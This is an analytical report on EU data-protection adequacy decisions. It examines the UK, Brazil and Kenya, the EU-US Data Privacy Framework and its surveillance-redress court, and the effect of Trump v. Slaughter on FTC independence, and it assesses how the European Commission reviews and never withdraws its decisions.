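The United Kingdom weakened its data protection law somewhat after the EU recognised it as adequate. Ministers probably did not weaken it further partly because they wanted to keep that status, which is the best evidence so far that recognition can hold a government back. The country is at the highest level because its law protects everyone's data and its regulator fines companies. It had already reached that level as an EU member, so the adequacy decisions at most helped to preserve it.

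Brazil's privacy law changed greatly, from scattered rules to a general statute with an independent regulator. Domestic campaigning and the GDPR's example account for most of this change, and EU recognition was probably a minor reason for the regulator's independence. The law protects everyone, which puts Brazil at the middle level, and the orders against Meta and Tools for Humanity suggest that it could reach the highest level if the regulator enforces the law consistently.

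Kenya's 2019 Act was a major change, but there is no good evidence that the prospect of an adequacy decision was a reason for it. The adequacy talks may have encouraged the draft amendments, which would matter most if they made the regulator more independent. Kenya is at the middle level, with a law that covers everyone and at least one court ruling that forced a foreign company to delete the data it had collected.

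## 2022 to 2026: the EU-US Data Privacy Framework

In Schrems II, the Court of Justice found that American surveillance law lacked strict limits and an independent body for complaints. The ruling left the United States without an adequacy decision for three years. The Biden administration addressed both objections without going to Congress. On 7 October 2022 President Biden signed Executive Order 14086, which binds federal agencies until a president revokes it. A week later the Justice Department published a regulation creating the Data Protection Review Court. On 10 July 2023 the Commission adopted its third adequacy decision on the United States, for the EU-US Data Privacy Framework.

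On the framework's commercial side, companies make promises that the FTC enforces, much as they did under Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield. On the government-access side, the order limits what intelligence agencies may do with Europeans' data and gives Europeans a way to complain. Government access led to both earlier annulments, but the most serious new problem, the FTC's loss of independence in June 2026, affects the commercial side.

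### What the order requires of intelligence agencies

The order covers signals intelligence, which is the interception of communications and other electronic data. An agency may collect such data only when necessary to advance an intelligence priority that the government has formally approved. It must also consider less intrusive sources and keep the collection proportionate, weighing the importance of the priority against the effect on people's privacy.

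The order lists twelve legitimate objectives for collecting intelligence, such as countering terrorism and espionage. It prohibits collection meant to suppress criticism or to steal trade secrets for American companies. Agencies may collect in bulk, but only for six of the objectives and only when they can't reasonably get the information through targeted collection.

"Necessary" and "proportionate" are the Court of Justice's terms, and they set a stricter standard for agencies than the old rule that collection be "as tailored as feasible". But they may not mean the same thing in the United States, because the Justice Department's regulation requires the Review Court's judges to interpret the order only in light of US law. The president can also add objectives to the order, and can keep an addition secret if publishing it would endanger national security.

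### A complaint from Leipzig

Suppose a translator in Leipzig uses an American email service and often writes to relatives in Iran. She suspects that the NSA has read her messages, but she doesn't need to prove it.

1. She writes to her German data protection regulator, which checks her identity and sends the complaint to Washington through the EDPB's secretariat.
2. The Civil Liberties Protection Officer, who works for the US Director of National Intelligence, decides whether the complaint qualifies. According to ODNI's *Data Privacy Framework* (2023), a leaflet from the Director's office, it must concern her own data and a violation after 7 October 2022. There must also be reason to believe that the data reached the United States after the EU became eligible, on 10 July 2023.
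3. The officer examines classified records and decides whether an agency broke the order or another relevant law. If one did, the officer can require a remedy, such as deleting her messages, and the agency must comply.
4. She receives a standard reply that the review either found no violation or led to a remedy. It does not reveal which, or whether the NSA ever had her messages.
5. She has 60 days to apply to the Review Court through the same regulator. Three judges hear the case in secret, and a lawyer with a security clearance, called the special advocate, argues for her interests. The advocate can read the file but can't tell her what is in it.
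6. The judges can overrule the officer, and their decision binds the agencies. She receives another standard reply.

The complainant has to decide whether to apply to the Review Court without knowing the reasons for the officer's ruling. She might learn more years later, because the Commerce Department must ask the agencies at least every five years whether they have declassified anything about her case.

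The Review Court is part of the Justice Department, although its founding regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Title 28*, calls it "independent and impartial". The Attorney General appoints the judges from outside the government for renewable four-year terms, may not supervise their daily work, and can remove them only for causes such as misconduct.

The administration couldn't just rely on the federal courts, because they dismiss claims from people who can't show that surveillance affected them. Christakis, Propp and Swire, in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*, explain that a statute creating a special tribunal would almost certainly have led to lawsuits over the status of its judges. In 2022 the three had themselves suggested basing the tribunal on an executive order and a regulation.

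### Who gained

The order's limits on surveillance apply to people of any nationality, but only people whose data came from a "qualifying state" can complain. The Attorney General has designated the countries of the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland as qualifying states.

| Whose data | Limits in the order | Complaint to the Review Court | Companies' promises under the framework |
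|---|---|---|---|
| A customer in Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the company is certified |
| A customer in Brazil | Yes | No | No |
| A customer in Ohio | Yes | No | No |

The rules on keeping and sharing intercepted data mostly helped foreigners. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, found that every intelligence agency now handles foreigners' information under rules aligned with those for Americans, according to its member Beth Williams (2026, in *International Cooperation for Data Governance*).

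The framework gives people in the EU a better way to complain about US surveillance than Americans have. An American who suspects the NSA of reading her messages has to go to a federal court, where she would probably lose because she couldn't prove it. Congress could have opened a similar procedure to Americans, but the European Commission had no reason to ask for one.

### One complaint and 3,700 companies

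The Commission's first review, in October 2024, concluded that the American authorities had set up the structures the framework required. Nobody had yet made a qualifying complaint about surveillance, so the Commission could examine the procedure but not how it worked in practice. In a report a month later, the EDPB urged the American authorities to check companies' compliance on their own initiative because so few people had complained about companies.

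The first qualifying complaint had arrived by November 2025, more than two years after the procedure opened, and the officer was still deciding it (PCLOB (2025)). So the Review Court can't have ruled on any case by then. In April 2026 Williams said the board's staff were reviewing how the procedure had handled the complaint and would report later that year. PCLOB's *Events and Press*, which runs past September 2026, lists no such report.

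The fact that there was only one complaint is little evidence that people were satisfied. In 2025, American agencies had an estimated 349,823 foreign targets under Section 702, the main surveillance statute (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026)). Most were probably outside Europe, but those in Europe had no way of knowing they were targets. The complaint procedure also never reveals whether a person was under surveillance, which gives people little reason to use it.

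About 2,800 companies had certified under the framework by the 2024 review, and more than 3,700 by November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). Privacy Shield had about 5,300 when the Court annulled it. Some of the companies that did not return may have decided that standard contractual clauses were enough, or that a third framework would not last either.

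### The General Court's ruling in Latombe

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, to annul the adequacy decision. The General Court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025, despite the two Schrems judgments (Wery 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*).

Latombe mainly argued that the Review Court depended on the executive. The judges replied that the Attorney General can dismiss its members only for cause, and that neither the Attorney General nor the intelligence agencies may improperly influence their work. They added that the Commission must monitor the American rules and can suspend or repeal its decision if those rules change.

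He also argued that an executive regulation could not create a proper court, because the EU's Charter guarantees a tribunal "established by law". The General Court found the guarantees equivalent in substance to those in EU law and did not require a foreign country to provide them in the same legal form.

Latombe's other major objection was that American agencies could collect data in bulk without a judge's prior approval. The General Court interpreted Schrems II as requiring, at a minimum, that judges can review the collection afterwards, and accepted that the Review Court meets this requirement. This may be the most vulnerable part of the judgment. The Court of Justice has required independent approval before police in EU countries can access stored telecoms records, and Latombe can argue that bulk interception by a foreign agency is at least as intrusive.

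Latombe appealed, and the Court of Justice had not ruled by late November 2026. The General Court had judged the adequacy decision on the facts of July 2023, so his case is poorly suited to raising objections to later events in Washington. Noll's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026), published on Verfassungsblog, says that many legal scholars considered the adequacy decision unlawful from the start because they thought surveillance was still disproportionate and the remedies too weak.

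### A watchdog with one member

Under the order, the Attorney General consults the PCLOB when choosing the Review Court's judges. The order also encourages the board to review the agencies' new policies and to review the handling of complaints every year. The cybersecurity news site The Record described this work as one of the board's largest projects.

In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, which left it with one member, the Republican Williams, and no quorum. JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025) reports that two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, had received emails asking them to resign within two days, and that they sued. In May a judge ordered their reinstatement.

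The D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended that order on 1 July (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). It then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The case was still open in November 2026, when James (2026) urged the court to protect the board in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

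The board has continued to publish staff reports. In September 2025 it announced that all the agencies had updated their policies and that none had reported a significant violation of the order (PCLOB). Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the intelligence committee, objected to a later report supporting Section 702 because the board's only remaining member was a former Trump appointee, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

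The staff's findings may well be accurate, since they concern written policies that anyone with access can check. But the board has only one member, so no one can dissent, and members now know that the president may remove them. European officials have to largely trust the board's reassurance about how surveillance works in practice.

### Section 702 after its expiry

Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026. Data collection under the law continues because the surveillance court approves it for a year at a time, and those approvals remain valid after the law lapses. The latest runs until March 2027. The Brennan Center, an American legal institute, points out that the court settled this question in 2008, when it ordered Yahoo to comply after the company refused to hand over data during an earlier lapse.

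An end to Section 702 would remove one of the laws that the EU's Court of Justice criticised in 2020, but few in Congress want that. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees hope to renew it before the new Congress meets, and that Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms.

The debate in Congress is about Americans' privacy. The disputed reform would require a warrant before the FBI searches the collected data for an American's messages, but not for a European's. The last renewal of the surveillance law, in 2024, added the FBI's internal approval rules for searching Americans' data to the statute. It also widened the range of companies that must help the agencies, less than a year after the Commission had found American protection adequate. Congress has not added any limit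 to the statute to satisfy the EU.

The Commission also lacks the surveillance court's ruling of 17 March 2026, which it would need to judge how the agencies behave. The ruling remains secret, although the deadline for publishing it passed on 13 September. A US senator says the court "found major compliance problems" (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*). The problems may concern only Americans' data, or they may show that the agencies ignore limits that also protect Europeans.

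### Trump v. Slaughter and the commercial side

The FTC Act of 1914 let a president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump removed commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in 2025 without citing any of these grounds. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the removal and ruled this protection unconstitutional, overturning a 1935 precedent. It reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power, so the president must be able to control it.

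In her letter to the Commission, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, EDPB chair Talus (2026) notes that the adequacy decision cites FTC commissioners' protection from removal as a reason for treating the agency as independent. That part of the adequacy decision is now out of date.

The FTC kept its powers, but Dvoretzky, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues expect its priorities to follow the president's more closely (*Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers*). The president could now, for example, dismiss commissioners who wanted to sue a certified company with White House connections for misusing European data. An executive order of February 2025 had already sought to bring the FTC and other independent agencies into line with White House policy (Hengesbaugh and Feiler).

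Article 45 calls for an independent regulator, and the EU defines independence strictly. Noll cites a judgment against Germany in which the Court of Justice required regulators to be free of government influence even when they supervise only private companies. He concludes that oversight cannot be comparable to Europe's when a president can dismiss commissioners without cause.

The Commission could reply by citing Argentina, which it recognised even though a ministry could dismiss the head of the regulator, but that decision came before the Court set its stricter standard. South Korea later had to give its enforcement powers to an independent body before the Commission recognised it.

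### The demands on the Commission

The day after the ruling, Max Schrems wrote to the Commission for noyb, the Vienna campaign group he chairs. In noyb's *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026), he argued that no other American body could replace the FTC, because the private dispute services have no general enforcement powers and the Department of Transportation is also subject to the ruling. He saw a lasting conflict between the EU treaties, which require independent regulators, and the US constitution, which now forbids them. He asked for an orderly repeal of the framework with transition periods, so that companies would not lose it suddenly, as they lost its predecessors in 2015 and 2020.

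Others asked for less. In *When the facts change, adequacy must be reviewed* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, called for a public reassessment and for the Commission to publish its legal analysis. Talus, writing for the EDPB on 31 July, asked the Commission to assess closely whether the ruling affected the framework and to keep the Board informed, but did not ask for repeal.

### Does the ruling reach the Review Court?

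Schrems also argued that the ruling destroyed the independence of the Review Court. He reasoned that if Congress cannot create an independent body within the executive, a president cannot create one by order. He added that any president can revoke the order.

Christakis, Propp and Swire reply that the ruling limits only Congress, because a president who restricts his own power to dismiss officials takes no power away from the presidency. They rely on older Supreme Court cases, including one from the Watergate scandal, in which the justices held that the executive must obey its own regulations while they remain in force. The 2026 ruling did not overturn those cases.

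They give two more reasons. The justices expressly left open whether the law may protect judges outside the ordinary federal courts, and the Review Court's members fall into that group. The justices also kept the rule that Congress may protect "inferior officers", who have limited duties and answer to a department head, and the members fit that description.

This is the better reading of the ruling. Schrems's argument works only if the ruling covers limits that the executive sets for itself, which the justices did not consider. But his other point still holds, because the three scholars defend the Review Court only "for as long as" the order and regulation remain in force. They stress that the government could repeal the regulation only through a public, reasoned procedure like the one required to adopt it. This protection is modest, because the Justice Department put the regulation into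 force in October 2022 without first publishing a draft for comment.

### What an executive order can and cannot secure

| Safeguard | Legal basis | How a president could weaken it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity and proportionality | Executive order | Sign a new order, or add objectives | In force |
| Review Court | Order and Justice Department regulation | Have the department change the regulation, or choose compliant judges as terms end | In force, with the first judges' terms ending in late 2027 |
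| PCLOB reviews | Statute and order | Remove members | One member left |
| FTC enforcement | Statute | Remove commissioners | Powers intact, independence lost |

The statutory bodies have been weakened more than those based on the executive order, which few people would have predicted in 2022. Noll suggests that the president could also sign an order promising not to interfere with the FTC officials who protect European data. He thinks this is unlikely because it would require good faith, which he does not see on either side.

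The order itself has stayed in force through almost two years of an administration that has otherwise tried to bring independent bodies under presidential control. The most likely explanation is that American companies need it. The order protects data however it reaches the United States, so companies that use standard contractual clauses also rely on it. Revoking it would endanger nearly all American companies' transfers from Europe, not only those of the 3,700 certified companies. The threat of losing EU recognition may therefore be deterring the US government from revoking the order, though no official has said so.

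A president can also weaken these safeguards without revoking them. The Attorney General will decide in late 2027 whether to reappoint the first judges, and the Commission would find it much harder to object to disappointing appointments than to a repeal.

### What would happen if the decision fell

If the Court of Justice annulled the decision only because of the FTC, companies could switch to standard contractual clauses, which European regulators and courts enforce. If it found the limits on surveillance or the Review Court inadequate, transfers under those clauses would also be in doubt, as they were after 2020.

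Christakis and colleagues add that Europeans would keep their right to complain after an annulment on commercial grounds, because that right depends on the Attorney General's designation of the EU. This is probably true, but the right is less secure than they suggest, because the order also requires a designated country to permit commercial data transfers to the United States. Companies could still transfer data under contracts, but an Attorney General who wanted to retaliate could use the annulment as a reason to reconsider the designation.

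In November 2026 officials on both sides defended the framework at a conference in Europe. Alex Greenstein, who runs it at the Commerce Department, said the ruling had no practical effect because the FTC can still enforce companies' promises. He added that companies, dispute services or arbitrators should resolve most complaints before they reach the FTC. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side and did not affect the other transfer tools. She said the Commission's assessment was "ongoing".

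Greenstein's answer shows that the FTC can still act, but the legal objection is that it no longer acts independently. The Commission has good reasons to wait, since repeal would disrupt thousands of companies and anger the US government, and the Court may settle the matter anyway. Dvoretzky and colleagues think the Commission is unlikely to repeal its decision, and they advise companies to plan for the Court to annul it.

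Schrems had not filed his new case by November. It could threaten the framework more than Latombe's if it reaches the Court of Justice through a national court, as his earlier cases did. In 2015 the Court held that when it reviews the validity of an adequacy decision in such a case, it must also consider events after the decision was adopted. The Court would then have to consider the removals at the PCLOB and the FTC's loss of independence.

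### Verdict on the United States since 2022

American rules changed more than they had after Schrems I, though without any action by Congress. Intelligence agencies must now meet a test of necessity and proportionality, and some foreigners can get a binding decision on a complaint.

The United States adopted the safeguards in Executive Order 14086 mainly to regain EU adequacy recognition. The order carried out an agreement in principle with the European Commission, and its complaints procedure closely follows the EU Court of Justice's objections to the Privacy Shield Ombudsperson. There is no sign of domestic demand for the procedure.

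The commercial rules are at the lowest level because they cover only data from Europe. The limits on surveillance reach the middle level because they protect everyone on paper, though only people whose data came from designated states have the right to complain. Nothing here reaches the highest level, because one complaint in more than two years is too little to show that the redress works, and the US government has removed most members of the watchdog that was supposed to check it.

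## 2013 to 2026: how the Commission reviews its decisions and why it has withdrawn none

The GDPR lets the Commission repeal, amend or suspend an adequacy decision when a country's protection falls short, but it has never done so, and only the Court of Justice has struck decisions down. Rijo's list of September 2026 includes all eleven decisions that the Commission carried over from the Directive and every decision it has adopted under the GDPR. The Commission amended some decisions in 2016 to commit itself to monitoring, and the British ones in 2025 to postpone their expiry, but neither change penalised a country. In November 2026 it was still working on the reassessment of the American decision that the EDPB had requested almost four months earlier.

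Because the Commission has never withdrawn an adequacy decision, a government might conclude that it can relax its privacy protections once it has one. The Commission argues that regular reviews and continuing talks keep raising standards, so it does not need to withdraw decisions.

### From occasional checks to a four-year cycle

The Directive set no timetable for reviews. The Commission checked Safe Harbor in 2002 and 2004 and Canada's decision in 2006, but National Law Review's *Adequate One Day Keeps Personal Data Transfer Problems (Forever) Away?* notes that the Commission did little about the older decisions before 2024. The Commission probably came closest to withdrawing a decision in November 2013, when it chose to renegotiate Safe Harbor instead.

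The GDPR turned the periodic checks that the Court of Justice had demanded in 2015 into a review at least every four years. The Commission may also set a shorter interval, as it did for Japan, South Korea and the United States. It has often missed its own dates:

| Decision | First review or expiry due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven older decisions | 2020 | Review published in January 2024 |
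| Japan | Early 2021 | Review published in April 2023 |
| United States | Mid-2024 | Review published in October 2024 |
| South Korea | About the end of 2024 | Review published in July 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Expiry in June 2025 | Extended to December 2025, then renewed until the end of 2031 |

A late review has no legal consequence for most countries, because the decision stays in force until the Commission acts. The United Kingdom is the exception because its recognition ends unless the Commission renews it, so delay disadvantages the British government. Open Rights Group's *Draft UK Adequacy Decision* welcomed the Commission's choice to keep an expiry date in the renewed decisions. But the Commission postponed the first expiry date because it was not ready, and the new period is six years instead of four.

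The European Commission attributes the delay in reviewing the eleven older decisions to its wish to take account of Schrems II and to the detailed talks that followed. The first reason is fair, since the judgment clarified what the Commission had to look for. But the judgment came in July 2020, and the review took another three and a half years. The Commission spent part of that time waiting for governments to fix problems. Israel, for example, issued its regulations for European data eight months before the review came out. Postponing a review until a country can pass it puts gentle pressure on that country, but data keeps flowing in the meantime under a decision that the Commission has reason to doubt.

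### The review of January 2024

The Commission asked each of the eleven governments to describe how its privacy law had changed since recognition and to explain its rules on police and intelligence access. Its staff also consulted public sources, regulators, oversight bodies and local experts. Each government could check the facts in the chapter about it before publication. The Commission then published a short report and a staff paper of more than 250 pages.

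The Commission concluded that all eleven still protected EU data adequately, now by the stricter standard of essential equivalence. It pointed to new laws closely modelled on the GDPR in Andorra, the Faroe Islands, Guernsey, Jersey and the Isle of Man, and to a modernised statute in Switzerland. It recommended that Argentina, Canada and Israel add to their legislation protections that existed only in guidance, regulations or case law. It set no deadline and did not say what would happen if they failed to do so.

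The Commission's report concludes, in almost the same words for each of eleven countries, that the country has "clear, precise and accessible rules" on police and intelligence access to data. They include Andorra as well as Canada and New Zealand, which belong to an intelligence-sharing alliance with the United States. The staff paper has more detail, but the report's uniform wording gives little assurance that the Commission assessed each country separately.

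This was also the first time the Commission had assessed government access in any of these countries. The Court had made such access a central part of the test in October 2015, so for more than eight years companies had relied on decisions that did not cover it.

Anu Talus, the EDPB's chair, sent the Commission a detailed response in December 2024. The EDPB (2024) did not question the outcome, but it found that the country reports did not consistently cover the same subjects. Its footnotes identify the gaps:

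| Subject | Countries whose reports left it out |
|---|---|
| Definitions of who is responsible for data | Andorra, Canada, Israel, New Zealand |
| Legal grounds for using data, other than consent | Israel, Jersey, Uruguay |
| General limits on people's rights | Argentina, Canada, Israel, Uruguay |
| Safeguards for automated decisions | Argentina, Canada, Israel, New Zealand |
| International commitments on privacy | Canada, Israel, New Zealand |

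Israel, whose renewal has attracted the most criticism, is in every row. Because the Commission had set out to describe only what had changed, a country may still have protections the Commission didn't mention. But a reader can't tell whether the Commission checked an unmentioned subject and found it unchanged, or never looked. The EDPB asked the Commission to make this clear in future.

The EDPB also wanted more information on government access. The Commission told it that the review had covered emergency powers and other general exceptions to privacy law, but the published papers did not include this analysis. The EDPB also asked the Commission to watch laws that let companies hand data to the police or intelligence agencies voluntarily. Oversight bodies cannot check these disclosures afterwards unless someone records them.

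The Commission says it gathered the EDPB's views and kept it informed during the review. But it did not ask for a formal opinion, because it reads the GDPR as requiring one only when it intends to repeal, amend or suspend a decision. On that reading, the regulators get no formal say when the Commission chooses to be lenient and leave a decision unchanged. They take part in reviews of the decisions adopted under the GDPR, and have offered to join the next review of the eleven earlier decisions.

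### Two studies of the Commission's record

Lynskey and colleagues compared 18 adequacy decisions with the European regulators' opinions on each. They left out only the British decision on police data. They recorded the main features of each decision in a database, using the same criteria for all, and later added the review reports to see which of the regulators' concerns recurred.

They found that regulators had lost influence over both new decisions, where the EDPB now becomes involved after the political agreement, and reviews. They argue that the GDPR can be read as requiring an EDPB opinion in every review, since another article tells the Commission to take into account the findings of "other relevant bodies". The Commission can answer that consulting the EDPB informally satisfies that article, and the text supports either reading.

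They also found that the Commission had renewed decisions even though problems the regulators had raised years earlier remained. For example, Canada and New Zealand still had no statutory category of sensitive data. The scholars find this hard to reconcile with a standard that had since become stricter.

They overstate one example: they write that Canadian law limits onward transfers only by requiring transparency, but PIPEDA also requires comparable protection for data sent abroad for processing. Their method can show where the Commission departed from the regulators' advice, but not whether the advice was right or whether departing from it made people's data less safe. Still, the Court of Justice has twice annulled decisions over problems the regulators had warned about, so the regulators' advice deserves some weight.

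In *EU adequacy assessments* (2025), the legal scholar Karen Mc Cullagh examines how well these assessments spread EU standards. She applies a model with several dimensions to successful and unsuccessful assessments under both the Directive and the GDPR. She concludes that trade considerations led the Commission to adopt some decisions that fell short of EU standards. In her view, the process and criteria have since become more robust, but the Commission still applies them inconsistently.

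Both studies therefore find a gap between the standard and how it is applied, though Mc Cullagh is more positive about the trend. It is harder to prove that trade affects the results. The Commission openly uses trade to decide which countries to talk to, so a country that gets an assessment is likely to be a valued trading partner either way. But the Commission both negotiates with the foreign government and judges the outcome. Lynskey and colleagues quote the scholar Michał Czerniawski, who says the Commission cannot be an "independent assessor" because it wants a particular result.

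### The case for dialogue

The Commission replies that an adequacy decision starts a relationship that leads to reform. Its best evidence is three changes from the review itself, none of which required withdrawing a decision. Israel wrote its regulations for European data, Canada opened government records to foreigners, and New Zealand closed a gap in its notice rules that the review had identified.

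The new laws in the smaller territories are weaker evidence. Guernsey passed its statute in 2017 and Jersey and the Isle of Man passed theirs in 2018, years before the Commission's detailed talks. They may have wanted to be ready for a review against the GDPR, but they are also closely tied to Britain, which was adopting the GDPR at the same time, and their banks and funds had European clients to satisfy. Didier Reynders, then the justice commissioner, told Agence Europe he was delighted that all eleven had brought their systems "into line with ours", but his remark does not show which of these motives led to the laws.

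A better test is how countries responded to the Commission's requests once it had renewed their adequacy decisions. Of the three countries it urged to legislate, only Israel has done so, and only in part. Almost three years after the review, none of the three has faced any consequences.

The lack of withdrawals does not show whether the threat of withdrawal works. The Commission would have withdrawn nothing if the threat worked perfectly, and it could also have withdrawn nothing if nobody believed the threat. Better evidence comes from cases where a government did less than the Commission wanted or weakened its protections. Canada let two reform bills die, the United Kingdom loosened its law, and the United States removed most of a watchdog's members, yet all three have kept their adequacy decisions.

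### Why the threat is hard to believe

Withdrawal would hurt European companies first. If Uruguay lost its adequacy status, a Spanish bank that uses a call centre in Montevideo would have to sign standard contractual clauses with it, assess Uruguayan surveillance law and document the result. Other European companies with Uruguayan suppliers would have to do the same. They would complain to Brussels and their own governments, while the people whose data became safer would probably never know.

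If the Commission withdrew a decision because of government access to data, standard contractual clauses might not help, so withdrawal would cause the most disruption where the danger to people's rights was greatest. The effects would also spread beyond the EU, since several other countries let data flow freely to places the EU recognises. This makes recognition more valuable, but it also makes withdrawal a more drastic step.

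Cost to Europe can't fully explain why the Commission has withdrawn no decision, however. Michael Birnhack, a law professor in Tel Aviv, points out that the EU is Israel's largest trading partner while Israel is only the EU's 25th largest (Birnhack, in *Israel’s EU adequacy status renewed*). The EU could withdraw recognition from a partner of that size at modest cost, and every other recognised country would take notice. Perhaps the Commission thinks the diplomatic damage would be too great. Withdrawing a decision would also mean admitting that it had let data go to a country without adequate protection, possibly for years.

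Even a weak threat of withdrawal can have some effect. Birnhack reports that Israeli privacy specialists were relieved by the renewal, and somewhat surprised because of the gaps between Israeli law and the GDPR, so they had evidently thought the Commission might refuse. If a government believes that losing recognition would cost its firms €200 million a year, and puts the chance at 5 per cent, the expected loss is €10 million a year. That is reason enough to write a rule for EU data, but not to impose a new statute on every business in the country. This would explain why so many of the changes made to keep recognition have been small.

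A sanction milder than withdrawal might be more credible. In her 2026 essay *Should the EU's adequacy criteria for international data transfers be changed?*, the law student Sanjana Shikhar proposes a status between adequate and inadequate, which a country could renew only by making significant progress. She also wants deadlines for assessments, and wants member states to be able to amend a draft decision instead of only voting yes or no.

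The intermediate status would be hard to reconcile with Schrems II. Companies would need extra safeguards for each transfer to a country that fell short, much as they do without a decision. The Commission already has two milder options that avoid this problem. It can narrow a decision to exclude a sector where protection has weakened, though it has never done so. It can also give every decision an expiry date, as it did for the United Kingdom.

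### What private litigation adds

As a litigant, Max Schrems could ask for the end of Safe Harbor without considering what it would cost exporters. According to Lynskey and colleagues, the Court's president, Koen Lenaerts, told the Wall Street Journal in 2015 that "the rule of law is not up for sale".

The risk of a judgment can also help the Commission in negotiations. On the day of the first ruling, its vice-president, Frans Timmermans, called it a confirmation of the Commission's approach to renegotiating Safe Harbor. A warning that the Court will strike down a weak deal is more credible than a threat by the Commission to end the deal itself. The American concessions of 2022 fit this account, since they closely addressed the Court's two objections. In court, though, the Commission defends its decisions. Asked about the pending appeal over the American framework, Commission official Louisa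 Klingvall said, "we will continue to defend the system that we have put in place", Duball reported.

Litigation is slow. Schrems's first case took more than two years and his second almost five, and each ended in an annulment that gave companies no time to adapt. Both cases concerned the United States, as does the appeal now before the Court. Campaigners have so far challenged the other decisions mostly by letter, with less success. Seventeen civil society groups wrote to the Commission about Israel in April 2024, and Computer Weekly reports that they got no response.

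They could instead follow Schrems and complain to a national regulator about transfers to another recognised country. A regulator that disagreed with a renewal could also use such a complaint to bring the decision before the courts. The older decisions look vulnerable because the Commission examined government access in those countries only once, in 2024, and did not publish all of its analysis.

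## What comparisons across countries show

Country histories can show when a government changed its law and what its ministers said about it, but not what Uruguay or New Zealand would have done if the EU had never offered recognition. Estimating that requires a comparison with countries that had no such offer. There are hardly any, because since 1995 almost any government outside the EU could hope for an adequacy decision.

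### 174 countries with privacy laws

Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws* counts 172 countries with such laws by March 2025, starting with Sweden in 1973. An average of 3.3 countries a year have passed their first law since 1973, and 5.4 a year since 2020. In posts later in 2025, Greenleaf (2025) added Djibouti and Gambia, though Gambia's bill still needed the president's assent. Simpson's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* uses a different list and finds data protection frameworks in 179 of 240 jurisdictions.

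Greenleaf's total includes the 30 countries of the European Economic Area, which don't need an adequacy decision. Roughly one in ten of the other 144 or so has one.

About 130 countries have passed privacy laws without getting an adequacy decision. This may mean that adequacy matters little. Or the hope of a decision may matter a great deal, because a government needs a good law before it can get one, and most governments that hope for recognition never receive it. We therefore can't tell from the number of decisions how much the hope of getting one influenced governments.

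Comparing countries with and without an adequacy decision understates the effect of adequacy if the hope of getting one has also improved laws in countries that don't have one. But the comparison also overstates the effect because the Commission prefers countries that already have good laws, and nobody knows which error is larger.

According to Greenleaf's *Global data privacy laws 2025*, twelve countries passed their first privacy law in 2023 and 2024, while the Commission adopted only one adequacy decision, on the United States. Since an early decision was unlikely, hope of one probably wasn't the main motive for most of these countries, though some may have been planning further ahead.

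### Other reasons to pass a privacy law

The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread through markets. A global company that must follow EU rules for its European customers often finds it cheaper to follow them everywhere. It then has a reason to support a similar law at home, so that its local competitors bear the same costs. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025) attributes the effect to Europe's position as the largest importer of digital services, its fairly open markets and the lack of alternative global standards, none of which depends on adequacy decisions.

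If the Brussels effect explains a law, large exporters should have changed their practices before parliament acted, and they should have supported the bill. If hope of adequacy explains it, the support should have come from firms that handle files for European clients, and the government should have approached the Commission. Studies of trade dependence can't distinguish between these explanations. One published by E-International Relations concludes that the GDPR influences foreign companies and governments because they depend on access to the single market. But an adequacy decision is a form of access, so the finding fits both explanations.

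The GDPR also binds some foreign companies directly. Petti traces this reach in *External Dimensions of EU Data Protection Law* to a 2014 case about a Spanish man who wanted Google to remove links to an old newspaper notice about his debts. The Court of Justice applied EU law to the American company because its Spanish subsidiary's advertising business was "inextricably linked" to the search engine. But in 2019 the Court held that EU law does not require Google to remove such links worldwide.

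The GDPR applies to foreign firms that sell directly to people in Europe, while adequacy mainly helps firms that handle data for European companies. If the GDPR's reach were the main cause, countries with many direct sellers should have legislated before countries with many call centres. The timing is evidence against this as a general explanation, because privacy laws spread rapidly between 2011 and 2015, before the GDPR existed.

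The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own data protection treaty, Convention 108, for signature in 1981. Countries outside Europe can join, and Argentina, Cape Verde and Senegal took part as members in the treaty committee's June 2026 meeting. The Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2026) on that meeting records 34 ratifications of an updated version, Convention 108+, which needs 38 to take effect.

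The treaty's influence is hard to separate from that of adequacy decisions. A country must have a privacy law to join the treaty, and the Commission counts international commitments in a country's favour, so a government may join partly to improve its chances of an adequacy decision. The clearest evidence that the treaty had an effect of its own would be a government that changed its law to join and never approached the Commission about adequacy.

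The influence of trade agreements on privacy laws is easier to check because the agreements have dates and published texts. The United States, for example, recently signed trade and data deals with Indonesia and two other Asia-Pacific countries, according to Inside Privacy's *Roundup of Cross-Border Data Transfer Developments*. A law passed to satisfy a trade agreement should come after the agreement is signed, and it can be looser than EU law because such agreements usually require only some legal framework. Scandals also have visible effects on laws, as the Benesse leak did on Japan's record-keeping rules.

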